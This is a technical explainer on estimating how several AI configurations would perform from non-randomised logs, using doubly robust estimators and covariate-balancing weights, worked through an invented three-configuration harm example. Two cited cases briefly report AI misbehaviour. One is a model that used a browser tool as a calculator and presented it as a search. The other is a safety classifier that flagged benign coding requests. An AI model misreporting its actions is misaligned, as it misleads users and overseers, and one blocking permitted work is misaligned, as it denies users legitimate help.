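# Comparing several AI configurations from non-randomised logs: doubly robust estimators and covariate-balancing weights

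## Why can raw averages from logs rank AI configurations in the wrong order?

Developers of AI systems often run several configurations at once, such as a model with and without a safeguard, or two models trained on different recipes. Their logs record how each conversation went, but only under the configuration that handled it. Estimating how every configuration would have done on the same conversations is a problem in causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with the effects of actions. Comparing plain averages can give badly wrong answers, which is why doubly robust estimators and covariate-balancing weights exist. Doubly robust estimators combine a model of the outcomes with a model of how conversations were assigned to configurations. Balancing weights make each configuration's conversations resemble a common population.

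An invented example shows how raw averages can produce the wrong ranking. A company has logged 4,000 conversations with its assistant. Before the system chose a configuration, a program read the user's opening message and gave it a risk score of 0, 1 or 2. Configuration A uses the model alone, B first screens requests with a small program called an input classifier, and C sends requests to a more cautious model. Reviewers later read each full conversation and marked whether it contained a harmful answer.

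| Risk score | All | Handled by A | Handled by B | Handled by C | Harmful, A | Harmful, B | Harmful, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 700 | 1,000 | 300 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1,200 | 200 | 600 | 400 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 800 | 100 | 400 | 300 | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Any | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% |

At every risk score, A's rate of harmful conversations is at least as high as C's, and at the highest score it is double. But A has the lowest raw average in the bottom row, with 7 + 4 + 20 = 31 harmful conversations in 1,000 (3.1%), compared with 78 in 2,000 (3.9%) for B and 41 in 1,000 (4.1%) for C. A manager who saw only that row would conclude that the safeguards do harm and switch them off.

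If A had handled all 4,000 conversations, it would have produced 20 harmful ones at score 0, 24 at score 1 and 160 at score 2, a total of 204, or 5.1%. The same calculation gives 156 for B, or 3.9%, and 124 for C, or 3.1%, which reverses the order of the raw averages. A looked good because only a tenth of its conversations were high-risk, compared with a fifth of the whole log and three tenths of C's. B's rate doesn't change because B handled exactly half of the conversations at every score, so its mix of scores matched the whole log's.

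*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a router, the component that picks a large language model (LLM) for each query. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, those queries lower that model's average score, and a developer who compares logged averages may conclude that the smaller model is better. Like the risk score in the invented log, query difficulty affects both which configuration handles a case and how the case turns out. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

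### Potential outcomes and contrasts

A conversation could have run from the same opening message under any of three configurations, A, B or C. Y(A) is the result under A, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and Y(B) and Y(C) are defined likewise. These three results are the conversation's potential outcomes. The log contains only one of them, because the conversation ran under only one configuration, so the raw averages miss the other two. Lopez and Gutman (2017), in *Estimation of causal effects with multiple treatments*, trace the idea of potential outcomes to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments and to Donald Rubin, who extended it to data without randomisation.

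For each configuration a, the target is E[Y(a)], the mean of Y(a) over the whole population. In the invented log, the three true values are 5.1%, 3.9% and 3.1%. A raw average instead estimates the mean outcome among only the cases that received a. Frauen and colleagues define the router's target in the same way, as the average utility if all queries had gone to one model.

Differences between these means are called contrasts. K configurations form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so there are three contrasts here: A exceeds B by 1.2 percentage points, B exceeds C by 0.8, and A exceeds C by 2.0. The first two add up to the third because all three refer to the same 4,000 conversations. Contrasts can also compare groups. Lopez and Gutman give the example of two conventional and three atypical antipsychotic drugs, where a researcher may want to compare one class with the other. Here, we could compare the model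 alone (5.1%) with the average of the two safeguarded configurations (3.5%).

A comparison should also state which conversations it covers, because the gap between configurations can depend on them. On A's own 1,000 conversations, which were mostly low-risk, C would have had a rate of 2.1% against A's 3.1%, a gap of one percentage point. Over the whole log, the gap is two points. Both figures are correct, but a company deciding which configuration to run for everyone needs the gap over the whole log.

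### Propensities and inverse probability weighting

The *propensity* of a configuration is the probability that a case with given covariates received it. Covariates are whatever the log recorded before the configuration was chosen. With K configurations, each case has K propensities, which sum to one. Across scores 0, 1 and 2, the propensity of A falls from 0.35 to one sixth to 0.125, while that of C rises from 0.15 to one third to 0.375. The propensity of B is 0.50 at all three scores.

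Inverse probability weighting (IPW) counts each case in proportion to one over its propensity. At score 2, A handled one conversation in eight, so each of those stands in for itself and for seven that went elsewhere. Here is the whole calculation for A:

| Risk score | Propensity of A | Weight | Harmful conversations logged | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 2.86 | 7 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 6.00 | 4 | 24 |
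| 2 | 0.125 | 8.00 | 20 | 160 |
| Total | | | 31 | 204 |

Dividing 204 by 4,000 gives 5.1%, the true answer. In symbols, with T for the configuration a case received, X for its covariates, Y for its logged outcome and e(a, X) for the propensity, the estimate is

(1/n) · Σ 1[T = a] · Y / e(a, X),

where the sum runs over all n cases and 1[T = a] equals 1 for cases that received a and 0 for the rest.

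The method also makes the estimate noisier. Nearly four fifths of A's estimate comes from 100 conversations, each with a weight of eight. If chance had produced 25 harmful conversations among them instead of 20, a difference of little more than one standard deviation, the estimate would have risen from 5.1% to 6.1%.

The propensities here were also easy to find by counting, because there is only one covariate, with three values. A real log contains the text of the prompt, the user's history, the time of day and much else, and hardly any two cases match on all of it. So the analyst has to fit an assignment model, a statistical model that predicts the propensities from the covariates, and any error in that model leads to errors in the weights. Frauen and colleagues call such fitted quantities nuisance components, a statistical term for quantities that are estimated only because the answer depends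 on them.

### What has to be true

IPW recovers the true rates only under three assumptions, which Hernán and Robins call consistency, exchangeability and positivity in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). The last two are also called no unrecorded confounding and overlap. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) make closely related assumptions for a pool of several LLMs, where each log entry shows the one model that answered. Consistency lets the analyst treat the logged outcome of a case that received a as its potential outcome Y(a). No unrecorded confounding means that the cases that received a are typical of all cases with the same covariates. Overlap keeps the propensity above zero, so IPW can divide by it.

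*Consistency* requires each label in the log to refer to a single configuration, but product names often cover more than one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the company brought back its model Claude Fable 5 with a new safety classifier, which flagged benign requests more often in routine coding and debugging. An analyst who pools conversations from before and after this change under the name "Fable 5" is averaging two configurations. The label may also name a model that didn't produce the answer. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a plan to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had first selected. If the log kept only the user's selection, an analyst would attribute some of the reasoning model's answers to another model.

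Lopez and Gutman, like Tsiourvas and colleagues, also require that one case's configuration not change another case's outcome. This condition fails when B refuses a user's request and the user opens a second conversation to ask again in softer words. Grouping the log by user partly fixes this.

*No unrecorded confounding* means that among cases with the same recorded covariates, the choice of configuration was unrelated to the potential outcomes. This holds by construction in the invented log, but in a real log it is an assumption about how people and programs behave, which the log alone cannot confirm. Lopez and Gutman give the example of studies of neighbourhoods and employment, where people in poor and rich neighbourhoods already differed in education and income before they chose where to live. Users of AI systems differ in the same way. Anthropic (2026) found in its Economic Index report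 on learning curves that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by its model Claude. The gap was still about three points within the same narrow task, and about four after further controls for the model used, the use case and the country. If experienced users also tend to choose one model and the log doesn't record sign-up dates, their skill will make that model look better than it is.

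Collecting more conversations narrows the interval around the wrong number without correcting this bias. Frauen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to remove confounding from router data, so it is risky to assume that they are.

*Overlap* means that every kind of case in the population had some chance of receiving every configuration. The invented log satisfies this condition, but only barely for A at score 2. If a fixed rule sent every score-2 request to C, overlap would fail, and no weights could show how A handles those requests.

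The covariates must also describe each case as it stood before the configuration was chosen. Suppose the company had discarded the opening scores and scored each conversation again at its end. Suppose C's cautious replies had calmed 200 of its 300 high-risk conversations, so that they finished with a score of 0 and no harm, while the other 100 contained all 30 harmful ones. At a final score of 2, C now has a harmful rate of 30% against A's 20%, although C had halved the rate among requests that were high-risk at the start. Adjusting the whole log for the final score gives C about 5.4% and A about 4.2%, which is again the wrong order. The final score is partly a result of the configuration, so adjusting for it removes the benefit that the company was trying to measure. The same problem arises with conversation length, the number of refusals and whether the user came back the next day.

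### Where such logs come from

Routers are the clearest source of confounding. The one described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and what the user explicitly asked for. All four plausibly affect how good the answer is. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as users switching models, so the propensities changed over time and the date of a conversation should be a covariate. By October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company was using its router to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. A raw comparison would make those models look worse because they received these harder conversations.

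Safeguards and staged releases also make assignment non-random. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two models have the same capabilities, but Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline requests, while Mythos 5 has none and is available only in a limited release. Whether the safeguard is present therefore depends on who the user is. Anthropic also explained at the launch that Fable 5's safeguards pass queries on some topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. These configurations closely resemble A, B and C, and nobody assigned users or topics to them at random. If a release reaches volunteers first and everyone else a month later, the date is a further confounder.

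Users also choose which model to use, and their choices vary with the task. Anthropic found that in February 2026, Claude.ai users used Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 34% of tasks typical of software developers and 12% of tutoring tasks. For each extra $10 in the hourly wage for the type of work, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points among developers using Anthropic's API.

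Archives of past evaluations can have gaps that are not random. Frauen and colleagues note that preference datasets cover only some pairs of models, selected by the policy that collected the data, and that annotators may skip long or difficult examples. When the configurations are training recipes, the number of training runs is a further limit, because one run per recipe is in one sense a single observation, however many prompts the trained model answers.

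### When a simpler method will do

The company should assign configurations at random where it can. Randomisation makes the propensities known and equal for every kind of case, so each configuration's raw average estimates how it would perform across all cases. In the invented example, about 1,540 conversations each for A and C would give an 80% chance of detecting the two-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. Rare harms require far more data. Distinguishing 10 harmful conversations per 100,000 from 20, with the same chance of detection, takes roughly 235,000 conversations for each configuration. A three-way test also sends a third of the riskiest requests to the model without a safeguard, which the company may be unwilling to do.

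*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a design that spares users from reading and ranking two long answers. Two LLMs answer the same prompt, and the system shows the user one answer, picked at random, to rate. The developer keeps the unseen answer for the analysis.

Replaying stored prompts avoids the assignment problem if the developer can run every configuration on every prompt and judge the results from the text. Each prompt then has an outcome for every configuration, so no reweighting is needed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a trial of replay for a related purpose, forecasting how a new model will behave. The company took conversations from an earlier model, removed a response, generated a new one with the candidate model and counted undesired behaviour. It analysed about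 1.3 million conversations, and its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5 from the rates it measured after release.

Some forecasts were much further off. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper on the same work, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live product, and less to changes in what users asked. An error common to all configurations may leave their ranking intact, but one that depends on a tool can affect a single configuration and so change the ranking.

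Replay also produces an answer but not the user's reaction to it. When the outcome is a rating or a solved problem, the score must come from another source. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) use a small randomised experiment. The experiment shows how users score a given output in a given context, replay shows which outputs each model would produce, and averaging the scores over those outputs gives each model's value. They prove that these two sources are enough, even when unrecorded user traits influenced the logged choices. The log is then used only to reduce estimation error.

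How much a confounded log helps depends on the size of the randomised experiment it is combined with. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on a summarisation benchmark, using a confounded log they built themselves. They measured regret, the average loss from recommending a model other than the best one for an article. With 20 randomised labels and 2,000 log entries, the best method that used the log had a regret of 0.0128, against 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 labels, the experiment alone was slightly ahead, with a regret of 0.0121. A developer who can collect a few hundred randomised ratings may gain little from adding a confounded log ten times the size.

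The proof requires that a model's output depend only on the stored context and the model's own randomness, not on anything unrecorded about the user. This condition fails in a multi-turn chat, because the user's replies shape what the model writes next. It fails for the company in the invented example because its reviewers judged whole conversations, and replaying an opening message under C does not show how the user would have replied.

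## How does a doubly robust estimator combine an outcome model with an assignment model?

IPW depends entirely on the assignment model. An analyst can instead use an outcome model, which predicts the expected result under one configuration from the covariates. The analyst fits it on the conversations that configuration handled. For A, the model could be the table of its harmful rates at the three risk scores. Averaging its predictions over the whole log again gives 5.1%. This method, called g-computation, needs no propensities, but it fails if the outcome model is wrong.

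Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) uses both models. It starts from the outcome model's predictions and then uses the propensities to correct them.

### The formula and its terms

The AIPW estimate of E[Y(a)], the mean outcome if configuration a had handled every case, is

(1/n) · Σ { m̂(a, X) + 1[T = a] · (Y − m̂(a, X)) / ê(a, X) }.

Here m̂(a, X) is the outcome model's prediction for a case with covariates X under configuration a, and ê(a, X) is the propensity from the assignment model. Hats mark fitted quantities, and m and e without hats are the true ones. Every case contributes its prediction, and a case that received configuration a also contributes the model's error, Y − m̂, weighted as in IPW. These weighted errors estimate how far the average prediction is off, and adding them corrects it.

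*High-dimensional model-assisted inference for treatment effects with multi-valued treatments* (Xu and Tan, 2022) gives the same formula for K treatments. One multi-class logistic regression estimates all K propensities, and each treatment has its own outcome model.

A single conversation's contribution to the estimate can be below 0 or above 1, even though the estimate is of a probability. Suppose the outcome model predicts a 14.6% chance of harm for A at score 2, where the propensity is one eighth. A conversation at that score that went to B or C contributes 0.146. One that A handled contributes about 7.0 if it was harmful and about −1.0 if it was harmless. Only the average of the contributions over the whole log estimates A's rate of harm.

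### Why one correct model is enough

Take all the cases that share the covariates X, and treat the two fitted models as fixed. A fraction e of these cases received a. If there is no unrecorded confounding, their outcomes average m, so the correction averages (e/ê)(m − m̂). Adding the prediction m̂ and subtracting the truth m gives the bias at X:

(m̂ − m) + (e/ê)(m − m̂) = (1 − e/ê)(m̂ − m).

The bias of the whole estimate is the average of this product over the population. The two factors are the relative error of the assignment model and the error of the outcome model. If either ê = e or m̂ = m everywhere, the product is zero, however wrong the other model is. This property is called double robustness. *Three routes to one answer* (Karim, 2026) gives the same product for a comparison of two arms, with one such term for each arm.

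The table uses configuration A as a check, pairing right and wrong outcome models with right and wrong assignment models. The wrong assignment model gives every conversation a propensity of 0.25, A's share of the log. One wrong outcome model is the least-squares line through A's data, which predicts 0.2%, 7.4% and 14.6% at the three scores. The other predicts A's raw rate of 3.1% for every conversation.

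| Assignment model | Outcome model | Average prediction | Correction | AIPW estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.25 | Correct table | 5.10% | 0 | 5.1% |
| True propensities | Straight line | 5.25% | −0.15 | 5.1% |
| Constant 0.25 | Constant 3.1% | 3.10% | 0 | 3.1% |
| Constant 0.25 | Straight line | 5.25% | 0 | 5.25% |

With the correct outcome table, A's errors sum to zero at every score, so the bad weights have nothing to distort. With the true propensities, the weighted errors show that the line overpredicts by 6.2 harmful conversations in 4,000, and the correction removes them. When both models are constants, AIPW returns the raw average that made A look like the safest configuration. The product formula accounts for the whole two-point error:

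| Risk score | Share of log | 1 − e/ê | m̂ − m, in points | Contribution, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.40 | +2.1 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0.3 | +0.33 | +1.1 | +0.11 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.50 | −16.9 | −1.69 |
| Total | | | | −2.00 |

In the last combination, the constant propensity and the straight-line outcome model are both wrong, but the estimate misses by only 0.15 points. The line predicts too much at score 1 and too little at score 2, and by luck the products of the propensity and outcome errors at the two scores nearly cancel.

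Errors in the assignment model matter more when propensities are small, because ê is in the denominator. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two cases with a true propensity of 0.05, where the model estimates 0.01 for one and 0.09 for the other. Both estimates are off by 0.04, but the first case gets nine times the weight of the second. In the product formula, the estimate of 0.01 multiplies the outcome model's error by −4, and the estimate of 0.09 multiplies it by 0.44.

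Ben-Michael and colleagues also split AIPW's error within a single sample into three parts: noise in the outcomes, chance variation in which cases entered the log, and imbalance in the outcome model's error. This imbalance is the difference between the model's unweighted average error over all cases in the sample and its weighted average error in the arm. The weights therefore don't need to come from accurate propensities if they balance the outcome model's error, which balancing weights are designed to do directly.

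### Standard errors and contrasts

An influence function measures how far each case moves an estimate from the true value. For AIPW with correct models, it is the case's contribution to the formula minus E[Y(a)]. In a large sample, the estimate's error is close to the average of these values, so the central limit theorem applies. Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, derives the resulting 95% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation of the n contributions divided by √n, so no bootstrap is needed.

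For A, with the correct table and the true propensities, the contributions have a variance of 0.311. This gives a standard error of 0.88 percentage points and an interval from 3.4% to 6.8%. More than four fifths of the variance comes from the 100 conversations that A handled at score 2. IPW with the same propensities would have a standard error of 0.96 points. The outcome model makes the estimate somewhat more precise because the weights multiply prediction errors instead of whole outcomes, but it cannot make up for scarce data.

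C's estimate of 3.1% has a standard error of 0.50 points, and its interval runs from 2.1% to 4.1%. This overlaps A's interval, which might suggest that the log cannot separate the two. But the right interval for a contrast comes from the contrast itself. In *Double Machine Learning based Program Evaluation under Unconfoundedness* (Knaus, 2020), an evaluation of several Swiss programmes for unemployed people, the analyst subtracts one arm's contribution from the other's for each case. The mean of these differences estimates the contrast, and their variance gives its standard error. The covariance between the two estimates enters automatically, since

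Var(A − C) = Var(A) + Var(C) − 2 · Cov(A, C).

The estimate for A minus C is 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.01 and an interval from 0.03 to 3.97, which barely excludes zero.

The covariance hardly matters in this example, because the correlation between the two estimates is only about 0.015. No conversation ran under both configurations, so none contributes a correction to both estimates, and the estimates are correlated only through the mix of risk scores in the log. The covariance would matter more if covariates explained most of the variation in the outcome, as prompt difficulty might for a quality grade. Suppose each arm's contributions had a variance of 2, of which 1.5 came from case mix and was common to both arms. Treating the estimates as independent would then give the contrast a variance of 4/n instead of the correct 1/n, which would double the standard error.

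### Cross-fitting

A real log has too many covariates for a table, so analysts use flexible methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees. These methods partly memorise the cases they were trained on. If the analyst then computes Y − m̂ on the same cases, the errors are too small, and so is the correction.

Karim measured this in data on 5,735 critically ill patients, estimating how a heart catheter affected deaths within 30 days. The outcome model's typical error was 0.30 on its own training cases and 0.42 on cases it had not seen. AIPW without splitting estimated that the catheter raised mortality by 3.3 percentage points, close to the 2.6 points from the outcome model alone. The estimates that used unseen cases ranged from 4.3 to 4.9 points. The true effect is unknown, so the comparison shows how large the problem is but not which estimate is right.

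Cross-fitting keeps each case away from the models that score it. For the invented log, the analyst would:

1. divide the 4,000 conversations at random into five folds of 800;
2. set one fold aside and fit both models on the other 3,200 conversations;
3. use those models to compute the AIPW contributions for the 800 set aside;
4. repeat this for each fold, and average all 4,000 contributions.

Fitting the models on one half of the data and estimating on the other would also separate the two tasks, but it would waste half the data. Cross-fitting avoids this loss by rotating the folds, and *On Doubly Robust Inference for Double Machine Learning in Semiparametric Regression* (2021) says it was developed for this reason. The early simulations in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) had already shown that estimates from overfitted models clustered around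 the wrong value and that cross-fitting removed this bias.

Karim and Fu (2026), in *When Sample-Splitting Choices Matter in TMLE and AIPW*, simulated 2,500 data sets of 3,000 cases each, with two arms and a known effect. When both models were random forests and the propensities were estimated on the same cases they weighted, nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect only 12% to 48% of the time. Cross-fitting both models raised coverage to between 91% and 100%. Cross-fitting the outcome model alone did not help. Coverage was 12% for one such estimator and 99.9% for its counterpart that also cross-fitted the propensities. With simple models and good overlap, sample splitting made no material difference.

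However, cross-fitting did not make the intervals accurate, and some were more than twice as wide as they should have been. Intervals from standard five-fold AIPW contained the true effect 93.8% of the time, but partly because the standard errors were 22% too large. The estimates themselves were off on average by about a quarter of the true effect. The estimate also depends on how the data are split into folds. Analysts can repeat the split and report the median estimate, adding the spread between splits to its variance.

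### How accurate the two models must be

Cross-fitting removes the effect of memorisation, but the product of the two models' errors remains. Kennedy bounds this bias by

(1/ε) · (typical error of ê) · (typical error of m̂),

where ε is the smallest fitted propensity and "typical" means root mean square. The standard interval is valid only if this bias becomes negligible next to the standard error, which shrinks like n^(−1/2). It is enough for each model's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). When a log grows sixteenfold, for example, the standard error falls to a quarter of its former size, so each model's error must fall to less than half. Machine-learning methods can manage that in favourable conditions, whereas g-computation alone would need its one model to converge far faster.

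With d covariates, the best worst-case convergence rate depends on how smooth the true function is, measured roughly by how many derivatives it has. A rate of n^(−1/4) requires more than d/2 derivatives. Kennedy gives the example of a function with five derivatives and 50 covariates, for which the best attainable rate is n^(−1/12). An analyst who represents each prompt by several hundred numbers from a language model is far from meeting the d/2 requirement, and has to hope that only a few of those numbers matter or that the functions are simple in some other way.

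Small propensities also loosen the bound. A common remedy is truncation, which replaces any fitted propensity below a floor with the floor. Karim uses a floor of 0.025, which caps 1/ε at 40. But if some true propensities lie below the floor, the truncated model is wrong for those cases however much data it gets, and the estimate relies on the outcome model for them.

The rate condition requires *both* fits to converge to the truth, so it differs from the double robustness shown above. Wang, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Rate doubly robust estimation for weighted average treatment effects*, call the earlier property *model* double robustness, which means that the estimate converges if either model is correct. They call the second property *rate* double robustness, which allows both models to converge slowly as long as the product of their errors vanishes quickly enough.

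If the outcome model stays wrong by a fixed amount while the error of the propensities shrinks like n^(−1/4), the bias also shrinks only like n^(−1/4). With sixteen times the data, the bias may halve, but the standard error falls to a quarter, so the bias doubles relative to the width of the interval. The interval therefore becomes less trustworthy even as the estimate improves. Xu and Tan make the same point about standard penalised regressions with many covariates, whose usual intervals are known to be valid only when both models are correct. Fixing this requires fitting the models differently.

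### Targeted maximum likelihood

Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE) uses the same two models but corrects the predictions before averaging them. For a yes-or-no outcome, it adds a multiple of 1/ê to each prediction on the log-odds scale, choosing the multiple so that the weighted errors sum to zero. With the straight-line outcome model and the true propensities, it also gives 5.1% for A. AIPW and TMLE are equivalent in large samples if the conditions for a valid interval hold. Karim used both to estimate the effect of quitting smoking on weight in 1,566 people, and obtained 3.32 kg and 3.33 kg. *Targeted learning in observational studies with multi-valued treatments* (Poulos, Horvitz-Lennon and colleagues, 2022) used TMLE to compare antipsychotic drugs.

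TMLE's estimate of a rate always lies between 0 and 1, but AIPW's can fall outside that range. If a configuration had no harmful conversations, the outcome model predicted 0.1% for everyone and the weights summed to 1.5 times the size of the log, AIPW would return −0.05%. In the simulations of *Causal machine learning methods and use of cross-fitting* (2024), the two methods performed similarly, except that cross-fitted AIPW gave senseless results in 2 to 12 data sets per scenario. Karim and Fu found that AIPW did better when overlap was poor: its intervals covered the true value about 91% of the time, and those of a common version of TMLE between 66% and 81%. Neither method is always safer, and a large gap between their estimates on the same log is a reason to examine the overlap.

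### Why one regression with indicator variables is no substitute

A common shortcut is to run one linear regression of the outcome on the covariates and an indicator for each configuration except the baseline. With two configurations, and covariates that enter flexibly enough, this gives a weighted average of the effects at different covariate values. None of the weights is negative, though the average may not be the one the analyst wanted. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2021) proved in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* that this guarantee fails with three or more configurations, because each coefficient generally also includes effects of the other configurations.

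The problem arises in the invented log even though the regression can include a separate indicator for every risk score. Relative to A, B and C both have a true effect of 0 at scores 0 and 1. At score 2, the true effect is −6 points for B and −10 points for C. All the figures below are percentage points.

| Compared with A | True average effect | Regression coefficient | From the arm's own effects | From the other arm's effects |
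|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −1.2 | −0.60 | −0.87 | +0.27 |
| C | −2.0 | −1.80 | −2.45 | +0.65 |

The regression estimates B's benefit at half its true size. Part of the shortfall arises because the regression gives high-risk conversations less weight than their share of the log, and the rest arises because C's effect biases B's coefficient. If the input classifier in B did nothing, C's effect alone would make B's coefficient +0.27, and the company would conclude that B makes conversations slightly more harmful.

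Least squares estimates B's coefficient from the part of B's indicator that the risk scores and C's indicator cannot predict linearly. The linear prediction uses the same slope for C at every score, but the correct slope varies with the score. B handled none of the conversations that C handled, and among the rest it handled 59% at score 0 and 80% at score 2. The unpredicted part of B's indicator is therefore still related to C's indicator within each score, so C's effects enter B's coefficient with weights of +0.046, −0.019 and −0.027 at scores 0, 1 and 2. These weights sum to zero, so a constant effect of C would cancel out, but an effect of −10 points at score 2 alone adds 0.27 points to B's coefficient.

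The bias can be much larger. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues imagine two schools of equal size that randomly assign pupils to small classes, classes with a teaching aide or ordinary classes, in proportions that differ between the schools. Small classes have no effect in either school, while aides raise scores by 1 in one school and have no effect in the other. The regression coefficient for small classes is about −0.47.

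Contamination disappears when assignment rates are the same for every kind of case, or when the other arms' effects are constant or vary in a way unrelated to the weights. The last case can occur in practice. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalysed Project STAR, a real experiment with these three kinds of class, they found that the effects differed greatly between schools but there was little actual bias. In a log from a router or a safeguard, the effects are more likely to be related to the weights, because such systems often choose a configuration according to the same risk or difficulty that determines how much it helps.

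Running a separate regression for each pair of arms keeps the effect of one arm out of another's coefficient. Using only the conversations of A and B, the coefficient for B is −0.75, which does not depend on C but still gives too little weight to high-risk requests. The coefficient for C from its own regression would weight requests differently, so the two coefficients would describe different populations. Letting every configuration's effect vary with the covariates, by adding interactions with covariates centred on their averages over the log, recovers −1.2 and −2.0 exactly. This is equivalent to fitting a separate outcome model for each arm and averaging its predictions over everyone, as AIPW does before its correction. With three risk scores the interacted regression cannot have the wrong form, but with a real log's covariates it can, and it does not use propensities to correct the resulting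 error.

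## How do covariate-balancing weights differ from weights built on a propensity model?

Ben-Michael and colleagues split the error of plain weighting, without an outcome model, into the same three parts as the error of AIPW. Give each conversation that configuration a handled a weight w(X), which may depend on the covariates but not on the outcome. The error of the weighted estimate is then the sum of three terms:

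- imbalance, (1/n) Σ 1[T = a] · w(X) · m(a, X) − (1/n) Σ m(a, X);
- noise, (1/n) Σ 1[T = a] · w(X) · (Y − m(a, X));
- sampling variation, (1/n) Σ m(a, X) − E[Y(a)].

Noise and sampling variation average to zero over repeated logs, so any systematic error comes from the imbalance. Here, that is imbalance in the true outcome function m rather than in an outcome model's error.

The analyst doesn't know m. With the true inverse propensities, they don't need to, because those weights balance every function of the covariates on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that no other weights do. Analysts therefore usually estimate the propensities, invert them and check the balance afterwards. Alternatively, they can list some functions that might make up m, such as the average of each covariate, and choose weights that balance those functions in the log itself.

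Balancing can improve on the true propensities within a single log. Suppose chance had sent A 110 of the 800 score-2 conversations instead of 100. With the true weight of 8, they would stand for 880 conversations instead of 800, so high-risk requests would count too much. Weights that balance the share of score-2 conversations would correct this.

### Two fits of the same logistic model

An analyst might assume that the log-odds of configuration A handling a conversation are linear in the risk score. This model is wrong for the invented log because it makes the odds change by the same factor with each one-point increase in score. The true odds fall by a factor of 2.7 from score 0 to score 1, but by a factor of only 1.4 from score 1 to score 2.

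Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a logistic regression, solves

Σ (1[T = a] − e(X)) · f(X) = 0,

once with f(X) = 1 and once with f(X) equal to the score. The fitted propensities therefore add up to A's 1,000 conversations, and they reproduce the total risk score of those conversations, which is 400. Neither equation involves an inverse propensity. Tan (2017), in *Regularized calibrated estimation of propensity scores with model misspecification and high-dimensional data*, studies a different set of equations for the same model:

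Σ (1[T = a] / e(X) − 1) · f(X) = 0.

Now the weights on A's conversations must sum to 4,000, and their weighted risk scores must sum to 2,800, the same totals as in the whole log. Tan calls the result a calibrated propensity score, a term from survey statistics that refers to these balance equations.

For A, the calibrated weights are exactly 3, 5 and 9. They give 700 · 3 + 200 · 5 + 100 · 9 = 4,000 conversations, with a total score of 200 · 5 + 2 · 100 · 9 = 2,800. Subtracting one from each weight gives 2, 4 and 8, which have the constant ratio that a logistic model requires.

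| Weights for A | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Weighted mean score | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.93 | 5.10 | 9.71 | 0.733 | 5.8% |
| Calibration | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0.700 | 5.5% |
| True inverse propensities | 2.86 | 6 | 8 | 0.700 | 5.1% |

The maximum-likelihood weights add up to 4,043, and the estimate in the table divides by that total. Dividing by 4,000 would give 5.9%.

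Both fits overstate A's harm, but calibration avoids one source of error. We can separate the sources by splitting A's harm rates into the straight line fitted to its data in the previous section and the residuals from that line. Maximum likelihood overstates the average harm rate by 0.72 percentage points, of which 0.24 arise because its weighted mean score is 0.733 instead of 0.7, and 0.48 because the harm rates curve upwards. Calibration has only a curvature error, of about 0.43 points. If A's harm rates had risen in a straight line, from 1% to 5% to 9%, calibration would have given the true average of 3.8% exactly, and maximum likelihood would have given 3.9%.

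Removing one error doesn't always bring an estimate closer to the truth. C's true rate is 3.1%, but calibration gives 2.9% and maximum likelihood gives 3.0%. The curvature lowers both estimates, but the maximum-likelihood weights also leave C's mean score slightly too high, which happens to cancel part of that reduction.

### Why small propensities matter more to calibration

Calibration has a general advantage when the propensity model is wrong. Tan shows that the bias of IPW is at most the root mean square of the propensities' relative error, e/ê − 1, times the root mean square of the outcome. The bound therefore depends on relative errors, while the likelihood is mainly sensitive to absolute ones.

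Suppose a kind of conversation has a true propensity of 0.05 but a fitted propensity of 0.005. Each of these conversations that received a then gets a weight of 200 instead of 20. This error raises the expected likelihood loss by only about 0.07 per conversation, but it raises the calibration loss, the function whose minimum solves the balance equations, by about 6.8. If the true propensity is 0.5 and the fitted one is 0.455, the absolute error is the same, but each loss rises by less than 0.01.

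Tan proves that a small calibration loss keeps the mean squared relative error of the fitted propensities small, as long as none of them falls too far below the true one. No such bound holds for the likelihood. Both fitting algorithms repeatedly solve a weighted regression, but maximum likelihood gives the most weight to cases with propensities near one half, while calibration gives the most to those with propensities near zero.

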